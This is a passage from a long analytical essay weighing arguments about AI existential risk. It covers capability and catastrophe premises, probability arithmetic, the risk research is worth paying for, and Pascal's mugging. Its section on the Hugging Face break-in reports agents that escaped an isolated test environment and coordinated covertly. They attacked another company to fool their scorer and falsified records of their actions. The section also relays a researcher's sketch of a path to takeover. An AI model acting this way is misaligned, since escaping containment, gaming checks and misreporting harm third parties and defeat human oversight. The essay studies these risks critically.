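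The philosopher David Thorstad applies the rule to a narrower claim in his paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, which examines Good's idea that a self-improving machine would set off runaway growth in intelligence. Thorstad argues that the growth would have to be extremely fast and last a long time, whereas good ideas usually become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A single bottleneck, such as the time it takes to run an experiment, could also slow the growth.

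This is a good reason to doubt a sudden leap, but a much weaker one to doubt that machines will gradually overtake people. A gradual change, however, would give people time to learn from early failures. Collier complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had assumed, without much argument, that there would be no such time.

### Price's three propositions

In his *New York Times* essay of 2013, Price tried to show that the capability premise is less extraordinary than it sounds. He summed up his case in three propositions:

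1. The level and general shape of human intelligence are products of biological limits and accidents.
2. That intelligence accounts for humanity's success, and more or less makes people who they are.
3. Technology is likely to let people get round the biological limits, either by changing their own minds or by building machines of comparable ability.

The limits he had in mind are mundane. A human brain has to fit through the birth canal, run on little energy, and evolve by mutation from whatever existed before. Computer engineers face none of these restrictions. Price compared human intelligence to Mount Fuji, a peak where people have lived for hundreds of generations and from which they dominate the surrounding country. Technology might now create other peaks of intelligence, perhaps higher ones.

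Most critics attack the third proposition, often on the ground that machines cannot really think. Price had several answers. To people who complain that nobody can define intelligence, he replied that it matters because of what it does, which is let humans control their environment better than other species can. Machines might do that better still, whether or not anyone calls it intelligence.

Other critics say computers will never write philosophy or appreciate the sublime. Price replied that a machine might be dangerous without doing either. He imagined an automated furniture factory that improves its output by taking over resources people need to survive.

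Price also had two more direct replies, which he called "the blow to the head" and "the blow from below". The first is that the brain is a physical object, so anyone who understood how it works could in principle copy what it does. With the second, he challenged critics to say how close machines could get to human intelligence. If machines could match a fish, or an early mammal, critics have to explain what biology did next that no machine could ever do. Price had no idea what that could be.

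These replies work well against the claim that intelligent machines are impossible, but less well against the claim that building them is very hard. Price admitted that the task might be beyond people for the foreseeable future, or that biology might already have reached some kind of maximum, but he asked whether readers would bet their grandchildren's lives on either being true. The stakes are a reason to take the prospect of such machines seriously, but they don't make it more likely.

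Even if all three propositions are true, they only show that a very large change is coming. They do not cover what the new machines would do, so an optimist could use them to predict the end of disease. Price knew this, and wrote that he saw no compelling grounds for confidence that humans would come through "in reasonable shape", and that this was a cause for concern. This is a weaker claim than saying there are grounds to expect a disaster.

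### Overpopulation on Mars

When Price was writing, the easiest reply was that none of this would happen for a very long time. In March 2016, for example, Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, told a conference in San Francisco that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng did think such robots might be possible some day. The following year Ng said that there was no clear path to sentient AI, and that it might take hundreds or thousands of years (Stanford GSB, 2017).

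The comparison is weaker than it looks. A Martian colony would fill up slowly, so the settlers could track its population and act when it became crowded. Whether AI would give as much warning is one of the main points in dispute. Ng's timescale was also for sentience, which Price's furniture factory example does not require.

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle the matter with data. In 2016 he asked 193 fellows of the main American AI society when they thought people would achieve superintelligence. Eighty replied. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results:

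| Expected arrival of superintelligence | Fellows who chose it (out of 80) |
|---|---|
| Within a decade | None |
| Between one decade and 25 years away | 6 (7.5%) |
| Further off than that | 54 (67.5%) |
| Never | 20 (25%) |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

In November 2016, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked anyone whether superintelligence was a threat. Russell had answered that it was "more than 25 years" away, and Etzioni had counted him among those who were not worried. Etzioni could equally have announced that three-quarters of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. An earlier survey that Bostrom used had asked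 about danger, and more than half of respondents gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically.

They also questioned whether 25 years was a good reason to wait, since people do not ignore climate change because its worst effects are decades off. The length of time matters only relative to how long preparation will take. If it takes 30 years to learn how to control a superintelligence and one is 25 years away, even work that starts now will finish too late.

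Etzioni replied graciously. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that scientists should judge the risk from data.

Ten years later, nobody has built a machine that beats people at nearly everything, so the fellows were right to give that no chance. But by late 2026 AI had proved famous theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for generations, and hundreds of AI agents (systems that use software to carry out tasks on their own) could work together for days on a single project. Few people in 2016 would have expected either within a decade, and the comparison with Mars now looks badly out of date.

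Newport still thinks that superintelligence is many key inventions away and that larger versions of today's language models will not be nearly enough. He may be right about machines that surpass people in every field, but that isn't a reason to put off the subject. People already work with systems that surpass most experts in some fields, and nobody knows how many inventions are missing.

The objection that a catastrophe is too far off to worry about is stronger against the more dramatic deadlines. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) reported in September that some people in the industry now warn that AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI companies, rejected that prediction, though he accepted in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026)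 that AI carries many real risks. Someone who agrees with him that AI won't exterminate humanity by 2030 can still worry that it might by 2050.

### Multiplying the steps

The catastrophe premise needs an argument of its own. Swoboda and colleagues describe the usual one in roughly five steps:

1. People cannot specify exactly what they want an AI to do. King Midas had the same trouble when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then tried to eat.
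2. Whatever its goal, an AI is likely to do better at it by staying switched on and gathering resources.
3. AI may improve itself until it is far more intelligent than people.
4. It will resist when people try to correct it or shut it down.
5. It will be able to out-plan them, so they will fail.

Etzioni had objected to this kind of reasoning before his survey. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes him saying that the dystopian view "equates intelligence with autonomy". He was right that the two are different, since a chess program can beat the world champion without wanting anything or doing anything except play chess. But companies now sell AI agents because they can act for hours without supervision, so the pessimists no longer have to imagine autonomous AI.

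A more general objection is that the story holds only if every step is true. Suppose each step has an 80 per cent chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are right is then 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so a person who found every step convincing should still think the odds are about two to one that the argument fails somewhere. If each step has only a 30 per cent chance, the chance that all five are right falls to about 0.002, or roughly 1 in 400.

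The calculation is correct, but it is easy to put the wrong numbers into it. The right number for each step is its probability given that the earlier steps have already happened, but people tend to judge each step on its own. This error matters a great deal if the steps have a common cause.

In a hypothetical case, there is a 25 per cent chance that advanced AI is inherently hard to control. If it is, each of the five steps has a 90 per cent chance of being right. If it isn't, each has a 10 per cent chance. Averaged over the two possibilities, each step still has a 30 per cent chance. But because the steps tend to be true or false together, the chance that all five are right is about 15 per cent, some sixty times higher than if they were independent.

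Swoboda and colleagues describe another possible route to the same end, in which people misuse AI or cause an accident with it, perhaps by creating a new pathogen. In 2022 researchers showed that an AI designed to find medicines could generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. This route doesn't require a superintelligence, so refuting the five steps does not refute it. But it is less clear that this route leads to extinction, since a weapon that kills millions of people can still leave billions alive.

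Several unlikely routes to disaster can add up. Four independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each would give about a 19 per cent chance that at least one led to disaster. But if the same fact makes all four possible or impossible, they are one danger counted four times, and the total is closer to 5 per cent, which helps the sceptic. Pessimists who treat the steps within each route as linked but the routes themselves as independent are choosing whichever assumption suits them.

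All of these percentages are made up, and the arithmetic doesn't show which ones are right. It does show that pointing to the many steps a catastrophe would require, or the many routes to one, is not enough to settle the argument.

### Why not switch it off?

Other critics think people would have plenty of chances to prevent the disaster. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie argued that a superintelligence would depend on humans for electricity, chips and data centres, and so would have a reason to keep them alive. They said it could do without humans only in a fully automated economy, and that people could change course at many points before they built one. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one".

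This is the many-steps argument with failures to stop a disaster as the steps. If people can make five attempts to stop a disaster, and each has a 70 per cent chance of working, the chance that all five fail is again about 1 in 400.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later chances would help much. They argue that once a superintelligence existed, it could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into computer networks and copy itself to other machines before anyone tried to switch it off. The safeguards would then fail together for the same reason.

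The weakness of this reply is that it takes the machine's powers from the definition of superintelligence. If the word means something that can outwit people at everything, then people cannot stop it by definition. A critic can answer that real systems will be good at some things and bad at others for a long time, and that people may be able to control them during that time.

Their case about the earlier chances is stronger, because it rests on how companies have behaved. People would have to recognise a dangerous machine in advance and agree to stop in order to avoid building it. Developers do not fully understand their own models and have often failed to predict what new ones could do. When FLI called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company joined. (Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for FLI.) Pinker's advice is sound, but the companies have strong commercial reasons to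 ignore it.

Swoboda and colleagues also consider the argument that the real danger is human recklessness, so dealing with ordinary failings such as carelessness, greed and bad regulation would be enough. They agree that this would prevent a lot of harm, but point out that people may need to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most. For example, a safety inspector who wants to prevent careless handling of chemicals needs to know which ones are explosive.

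### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make one of the most detailed recent cases against the catastrophe premise. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. They later clarified, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that they did not mean mundane or predictable.

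They expect AI's abilities to keep growing indefinitely. But they think the usual idea of superintelligence makes little sense, because people can use AI too. They focus instead on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have almost the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better tools and more knowledge.

This directly challenges Price's second proposition, that intelligence accounts for humanity's success. If tools matter more, people can let AI become very capable while limiting what it can access. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend methods that engineers already use, such as audits, constant monitoring, automatic cut-outs, and giving each program only the access it needs for its task. But intelligence also produced the tools, and a machine that could invent better ones might gain power in ways nobody had thought to restrict.

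They also argue that people take up new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are costly. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures after Edison opened his first central power station.

For the same reason, they doubt the story of the paperclip maximiser. They imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and tries to steal them. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone gave it control of anything important.

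Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of catastrophe a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true chance might be zero and further research could show whether it is. Their example is an asteroid called YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and then further measurements settled the question.

By that definition, calling a risk speculative is a reason to study it. Astronomers kept watching YR4 even though the chance of an impact might have been zero, and they continued until they knew. The definition better supports Narayanan and Kapoor's opposition to drastic measures, such as restricting control of powerful AI to very few people or organisations, which they think would make other dangers worse. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that speculative risks deserve less priority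 and that people can control AI without first aligning its goals with human goals.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An accident in July 2026 tested some of these claims. OpenAI had put its models in what it called a "highly isolated environment" to measure how well they could break into software. Some got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew who was responsible, and that the immediate harm was limited.

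At first most people assumed the agents had wanted to steal the answers to their test. The following month, three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, had expected to find a few separate escapes.

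Cotra (2026) explained in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to get the answers, but expected the automatic scorer to check how they had done so. Most joined the attack to learn more about the scorer so that they could fool it. Some gave up on their own tasks to help the group, and some tried to falsify the records of what they had done.

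This is quite close to what the pessimists predicted. Nobody told the agents to commit a crime, and nothing in the investigation suggests they hated anyone. They were trying to get a good score, much as Price's factory was trying to make furniture, and they used means nobody had approved. It is no longer reasonable to call that part of the prediction far-fetched.

The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to cheat in a test, not to seize power, and they had no means of killing large numbers of people. Suppose a sceptic had given each of the five steps a 30 per cent chance, then raised the first two to 90 per cent because of the incident. The combined probability would rise ninefold, from about 1 in 400 to about 1 in 45, but most of the remaining doubt is about steps that the incident did not test.

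Cotra was much more alarmed. She wrote that, compared with the cheating people had seen six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She meant how far the agents' behaviour had moved, not the probability of a takeover. She thought agents would probably be able to set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company within six months. They might then corrupt the company's later models and eventually take power from governments that had come to depend on them, though each of these further steps is uncertain.

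Others thought the main problem was poor security. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited systems used in nuclear plants, told Booth that OpenAI's environment had never been properly sealed. OpenAI also treated the incident mainly as a security matter at first. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* later acknowledged that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies" to solve hard tasks. Both explanations can be true, since a breach requires both a weakness in security and behaviour that exploits it.

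Some accounts also went well beyond the evidence. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as a series of secret "civilizations" in a post that spread widely. In *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus (2026) endorsed the neuroscientist Anil Seth's complaint that this language was misleading. But Seth agreed that the agents had done bad things nobody expected, and that companies needed much better ways to contain them.

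The incident was awkward for Kapoor and Narayanan, who had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that a badly behaved system would fail its early tests and go back for redesign. These agents misbehaved during a test, and the test itself put another company at risk. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admitted that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise before a product's release, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

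They still think the incident supports their wider view. They argue that known methods would have prevented it, and that people discovered the agents' bad behaviour while the agents were far from able to do serious harm and were poor at hiding what they had done. If AI continues to fail in small and visible ways first, people will have time to respond.

Cotra drew the opposite lesson from the same agents. They were trying to deceive an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people. She thinks they could easily have hidden if that had been their aim. If she is right, their clumsiness is not much reassurance about the next group of agents.

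## How small a probability is worth studying?

Someone who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at only 1 in 400 still has to decide whether the danger deserves any research. People ignore some risks of that size and pay a lot to reduce others, depending on what they stand to lose. Philosophers of science have debated since the 1950s how sure someone needs to be before dismissing a possibility, and Price based much of his case for the risk centres on that debate.

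### Inductive risk

Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. A chemist should be very sure before declaring that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison, but a factory can pass a batch of belt buckles on much weaker evidence. Rudner wondered how high a probability the designers of the atomic bomb had demanded before accepting that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever considered the question in that form.

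Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. She took the term "inductive risk" from the philosopher Carl Hempel, who used it for the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. She argued that scientists should weigh this chance by how serious the consequences of each error would be.

Her main example was dioxin, a toxic pollutant. In a study published in 1978, researchers gave it to rats and checked their livers for tumours. Other scientists later examined the same slides and disagreed about how many of the rats had cancer. The study also had only 50 female rats at each dose, too few to reveal one extra cancer per hundred animals, so a low dose that looked safe might not have been. Countries that assumed there was a safe dose allowed about a hundred times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not. The looser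 limits risked causing more cancer, while the stricter ones risked restricting businesses needlessly.

The emergency room and the criminal court, which Price later borrowed, come from a 2007 chapter by Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. The contrast between them fits a simple formula. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *M* the cost of missing a real one, and *F* the cost of reacting to a false one. Reacting is the better bet when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

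*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

A hospital that considers a missed heart attack 99 times as bad as an unnecessary admission should admit anyone whose chance of a heart attack is above 1 per cent. By the same reasoning, a court that considers a wrongful conviction 99 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal should convict only if it is more than 99 per cent sure of guilt.

The stakes affect what people should do about a probability, but they don't change the probability itself. Douglas says that wanting something to be true is still a bad reason to believe it. She also thinks some chances are too small to bother with, such as the chance of being struck by a meteorite. The formula has no such lower limit, so it implies that people should react to almost anything if *M* is large enough.

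Some philosophers replied to Rudner that scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 5 per cent has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5 per cent. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but thinks his conclusion holds for scientists who advise governments.

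The risk centres do not need to win this dispute, because even Rudner's opponents accepted that values help decide which problems scientists study. Inductive risk is a bigger problem for a critic who says that a danger is too unlikely to investigate. That conclusion could also be wrong, so the critic needs enough evidence to justify risking the consequences of an error.

### High stakes, low bar

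In his 2022 essay, Price turned this into the rule that a worse disaster deserves attention at a lower probability. He wanted a slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation", and first suggested "high stakes/low bar". He later called the rule "big bang, low bar".

Price explained this with the example of a ship in cold waters. A captain who sees no compelling reason to expect icebergs may still be reckless to go at full speed, because he needs a compelling reason to be confident that there are none. Price thinks NASA made the same mistake when it ignored warnings about the rubber seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*. He also compared dismissing a risk hastily to reckless driving, which is wrong even if the driver is lucky and hits nobody.

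This is a form of the precautionary principle. The weak version of the principle holds that a lack of proof is no excuse for ignoring a serious danger. The strong version holds that nobody should go ahead with something until they have shown that it is safe. The strong version is unworkable for extinction, since nobody can show that the chance is exactly zero. It would also forbid a new vaccine technology that might prevent a pandemic, because the technology might conceivably cause one. Price's captain can avoid the ice by taking a slower route to the south, but in other cases both options may be dangerous.

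The rule sets no minimum probability. Price used 5 per cent when he applied it to cold fusion, on which he later lost several bets. He admitted he was not sure how to give strange ideas a fairer hearing without "opening the floodgates". To choose which of these ideas to study, a funder needs to compare the cost of each study with what it might achieve.

### What a centre has to achieve

A funder who wants to do the most good should pay for a study if

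Δ*p* × *L* > *C*,

where *C* is the cost, *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and Δ*p* is the amount by which the study can be expected to reduce its probability.

*The Survival of Humanity*, a Scientific American guest blog post, gives a similar formula, in which the priority of a danger is the harm times the risk, divided by the cost of "effective prevention". But nobody knows in advance whether research will lead to effective prevention. A large risk may be a poor subject for research if no finding could reduce it. Δ*p* also cannot exceed the original risk and is usually much smaller.

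Rees told Scientific American in 2015 that CSER would have earned its keep if it reduced the probability of catastrophe by "one part in a million". There are about 8.2 billion people, so a reduction of one in a million would save 8,200 lives on average. If a centre costs $10 million a year and achieves this with one year's work, it saves a life for about $1,200.

His remark could also mean that the risk would fall by a millionth of its own size. If the risk started at 1 per cent, that would save only 82 lives, at more than $120,000 each.

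The $10 million could also save lives in other ways. GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities, estimates that the ones it recommends save a life for $3,500 to $5,500, according to the news article *Want to help save the most lives possible*. At $5,000 per life, $10 million would save 2,000 people. To match this, the centre would have to reduce the probability of extinction by 2,000 divided by the world's population of 8.2 billion, or about 1 in 4.1 million.

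The answer doesn't depend much on the exact cost of saving a life. GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* (2023) estimates it at about $3,000 for malaria prevention in Nigeria. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) implies a figure nearer $10,000, because the foundation, formerly called Open Philanthropy, believes the roughly $1 billion it had already committed saved over 100,000 lives. The break-even probability is 1 in 2.5 million at $3,000 per life and 1 in 8.2 million at $10,000. It should perhaps be a little higher, because malaria charities mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person.

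Nobody could ever measure such a small reduction, because CSER has only one planet to observe. If the risk of extinction is 1 per cent and the centre just breaks even, a researcher would need more than 300 billion copies of the Earth with the centre, and as many without it, before the difference was even as large as the random variation. The dioxin researchers, with 50 rats, could not detect an effect of one in a hundred.

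The calculation therefore cannot prove that a centre is worth its money, but it shows what a supporter has to believe. The larger the share of a danger that a year's work is expected to remove, the smaller the danger can be and still justify the cost. This share is an average that allows for failure, so a 1 in 100 chance of removing a tenth of the danger counts as one thousandth.

| Expected share of the danger removed by a year's work | Smallest danger that justifies $10 million |
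|---|---|
| One tenth | 1 in 410,000 |
| One thousandth | 1 in 4,100 |
| One hundred-thousandth | 1 in 41 |

The first row is extremely optimistic about what a few dozen researchers could achieve, and the last may be too pessimistic for a subject that hardly anyone has studied. Under the middle row's assumptions, studying a danger is easily worth $10 million if it has a 1 per cent chance of happening, but not if the chance is 1 in a million.

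Many people think the risk is far lower than any of these figures. *The case for reducing existential risks*, by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, reports a survey in which over 30 per cent of Americans put the chance of extinction within 50 years at less than 1 in 10 million. If they are right, even a centre that removed the whole danger would save at most 820 lives on average, and the money would be better spent on fighting malaria. But they would need very good evidence to be that sure about technologies nobody has built yet.

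### Counting people who do not exist yet

So far the sum has included only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent all future lives, and Bostrom thinks these are most of what humanity would lose. If a billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) argued that on many theories of value, even fairly small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. Assuming 10¹⁶ future lives, Bostrom calculated that reducing the risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. By the same calculation, reducing the risk by Rees's one in a million would be worth 10 billion lives, more than the present population, and a $10 million centre would break even if it reduced the risk by 1 in 5 trillion.

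Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that estimates like these are inflated. One reason to think so is that humanity could survive one danger and be destroyed by a later one. Suppose each century has a 20 per cent chance of being humanity's last. Then preventing extinction this century gains only four more centuries on average. If the population stays about the same, counting future people makes the loss from extinction about five times as large, whereas Bostrom's figure makes it more than a million times as large.

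This is awkward for anyone who thinks the risk is high and will stay high, because humanity then probably has a short future to protect. Toby Ord avoids the problem in *The Precipice* by arguing that the present danger is temporary and that humanity could become much safer if it gets through it. He may be right, but then the value of a centre's work this year depends on a guess about how safe people will be thousands of years from now.

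There is also a moral disagreement about whether to count future people. Some people think that never existing is no loss to a person, so they would still count only the 8.2 billion people alive today. The case for a risk centre is stronger if it holds with that number, because it then doesn't depend on a view about the distant future.

### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying tiny probabilities by huge rewards can lead to absurd decisions. Yudkowsky named the problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*, after Blaise Pascal, the French philosopher who argued that a chance of eternal happiness makes it worth betting on God. Yudkowsky pointed out that a few symbols are enough to write an unimaginably large number, so a promised reward can grow much faster than its probability shrinks.

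*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents this problem as a short dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back far more money the next day. Pascal sensibly refuses, because the more the man promises, the less likely he is to pay. The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that he will keep his word, so the mugger offers him an extra 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. The expected gain is 100 happy days, and the money in the wallet is worth only one, so Pascal hands it over.

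In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour replaced the magic with existential risk. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret organisation is preparing a plague that will kill everyone. The only company with a vaccine also brews the pub's beer, and it is £2 short on its electricity bill, so the stranger asks the descendant to buy a pint. The descendant gives the story a 1 in a quadrillion chance of being true. But with ten quadrillion future lives at stake, buying the pint would save ten lives on average.

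The stranger then warns Pascal that he will face the same problem with everything he does. If he drives to one shop rather than another, he might crash into a diplomat who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that he can invent an equally silly story about the other shop, so the two should cancel out. The stranger says they won't cancel exactly, and even the smallest difference matters when so many lives depend on it.

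Pascal could keep his £2 if he counted only people who are alive now, because that limits how many lives the mugger can promise to save. A 1 in a quadrillion chance of saving all 8.2 billion of them is worth about eight millionths of a life, or 4 cents at $5,000 a life. Rees's argument also works if only the present population counts, so Pascal could accept it and still refuse the mugger. Bostrom's version, with 10¹⁶ lives, has a limit too, but it is so high that Pascal would have to pay.

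Defenders of the centres say the comparison is unfair. The EA Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* points out that the problem requires a tiny probability as well as high stakes, and that people sometimes wrongly apply the term to high-stakes cases regardless of probability. Price's guess of up to 10 per cent, for example, is far higher than 1 in a quadrillion.

This reply only partly succeeds. Price was guessing the chance of a disaster, but a donor pays for a reduction in that chance, which may be one in millions even if the danger is large. The entry gives a better answer by comparing work on existential risk to voting. One vote hardly ever decides a national election, yet many people think it is worth casting because millions of votes together do. Similarly, a thousand years of work by $10 million centres might reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. Each year's work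 would then reduce it by one in a million on average.

People know that votes can affect an election because officials count them and past elections show how often the result is close. Nobody has comparable evidence that a thousand years of work by risk centres would achieve anything.

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own calculations. This is also good advice for donors, because someone who ranks a hundred projects using rough guesses will often put the one they have overestimated most at the top. They should therefore be most suspicious of a spectacular result that depends on a made-up number.

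### Costs outside the budget

A centre also uses money that could have done good elsewhere. According to *Democratising Risk*, existential-risk institutions have received hundreds of millions of dollars from donors. At $5,000 a life, every $100 million could have saved 20,000 people. The break-even calculation already includes this cost, though it leaves out any attention the centres draw away from present problems. It also assumes that the donors would otherwise have given the money to the best health charities, which many might not have done.

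A false alarm could cost far more than running the centre. Suppose a centre's warnings have a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading governments to impose a needless ban that costs the world $1 trillion. The expected cost is $1 billion, a hundred times the centre's annual budget. Price's claim that false positives are cheap is true only of the time and money spent on the research.

On the other hand, a study can prevent a needless ban. Douglas notes that a scientist using a given test can make one kind of error rarer only by making the other more common, but that a better test can reduce both. If a $10 million study has even a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing that $1 trillion mistake, this benefit alone is worth $100 million. Early research can therefore pay for itself even if the danger is imaginary, provided that the researchers are willing to say so, though a centre that raises money by sounding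 the alarm has a reason not to.

Research can also make a danger worse. Rees told Scientific American that he worried about "gain of function" experiments, in which scientists alter a virus in ways that may make it more dangerous, often to find out which viruses could cause a pandemic. The altered virus might escape from the laboratory, or somebody might copy the method. The guest post in Scientific American suggested that governments consider banning the publication of the genomes of smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus. Warnings can have a similar effect. Fear of what AI might do was one reason Musk co-founded OpenAI, which then helped speed up AI development.

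The chance of doing harm can wipe out most of the expected benefit. Suppose a centre has a 51 per cent chance of reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million and a 49 per cent chance of increasing it by the same amount. It would save only 164 lives on average, compared with the 2,000 that its budget could save elsewhere. This objection is serious for laboratory work on dangerous viruses, but much weaker for a study of how governments could detect an outbreak sooner.

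### What the argument can justify

A more expensive response has to reduce the risk by more to be worth its cost. At $5,000 a life, a $1 trillion restriction would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 2.4 percentage points. Governments in rich countries often spend far more than that to save a life, and at $10 million a life the same restriction would have to reduce the risk by only about 1 in 80,000. But whatever value people put on a life, a $1 trillion restriction has to do 100,000 times as much good as a $10 million study to be worth its cost. Showing that a danger is worth studying therefore does very little to justify a ban.

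The argument for studying a danger is convincing when there is evidence that it could arise and researchers can explain how their work might reduce it. The argument then holds even when counting only people alive now, and a chance of catastrophe around 1 in 1,000 is enough if a year's research can be expected to remove a few thousandths of the danger. Engineered pandemics meet both conditions, because natural pandemics already kill millions of people and better surveillance could catch an outbreak earlier. AI also meets them, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed that AI systems can evade their developers' controls, and researchers can look for ways to prevent this.

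The argument for studying an improbable catastrophe fails when it relies on a huge number of future lives to make up for a lack of evidence. The same reasoning would justify research into demon-summoning, even though nobody can explain how that research would make anyone safer.

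## Have ridiculed warnings turned out to be right?

Nobody funds research into demon-summoning, because there is no evidence that demons exist. A real danger might seem just as groundless if no respectable scientist had examined it, since evidence of a danger usually comes from people who have looked for it. Price worried that ridicule can stop anyone from looking. In the past, people have ridiculed some warnings that were correct and others that were wrong, and they have believed at least one that was badly wrong.

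### How a reputation trap works

In Price's account, the trap begins when scientists make a surprising claim, other laboratories cannot reproduce it, and the subject gets a bad name. Scientists with good reputations then avoid the subject for fear of damaging them, so most of those who continue already have low standing. Journals reject their papers without review. Outsiders see no good evidence in good journals and conclude that the original verdict was right. Price pointed out that this reasoning is circular. Critics ignore the new results because the subject is pseudoscience, and they "know" it is pseudoscience because some experiments failed decades ago.

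The trap is also hard to criticise, because a scientist who asks whether colleagues dismissed a subject too quickly will seem to be defending it and so lose standing.

Price accepted that these traps are often useful, since scientists cannot keep reopening every settled question. But Barry Marshall and Robin Warren faced years of scepticism for saying that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, and patients received worse treatment during that time. The two later won a Nobel Prize for the discovery. Price asked what would happen if a maverick instead spotted an overlooked route to a new pandemic, where a similar delay might lead to millions of deaths.

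The idea of the trap is too easy to apply. In 2017 a physicist on the committee for an anthology of Australian science writing vetoed an article by Price, who took this as another example of the trap. Perhaps it was, but the physicist may just have thought the article was wrong. Neglected truths and ordinary mistakes both meet with silence and rejection, so neither reaction helps much in telling them apart.

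### Cold fusion

The article was about cold fusion, Price's main example. In March 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, two chemists working at the University of Utah, announced that they had produced nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the Sun, on a laboratory bench. They had passed a current through heavy water using electrodes of palladium, a metal that absorbs large amounts of hydrogen, and reported more heat than they had put in. The science writer Philip Ball reports in *Has the case for fusion gone cold?* that other laboratories rarely saw the extra heat and could not find the neutrons and gamma rays that fusion should give off. Within months most physicists had dismissed the claim.

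Price returned to the subject in 2011, when the Italian engineer Andrea Rossi said he had a working cold-fusion reactor. In a 2015 essay, Price argued that because the world badly needed clean energy, wrongly dismissing cold fusion could do great harm, whereas wrongly taking it seriously would waste only some time and money. According to the blog post *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), his complaint was that scientists put cold fusion in the same class as alien abductions and Bigfoot.

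Price later suggested that a 5 per cent chance that cold fusion was real would be enough to justify serious attention, a threshold he thought generous to his opponents. They agreed with the principle but thought the chance was far lower, and several bet against him at long odds. Price would win if, after three years, either Rossi or the Californian company Brillouin Energy had evidence that made it more likely than not that their device worked.

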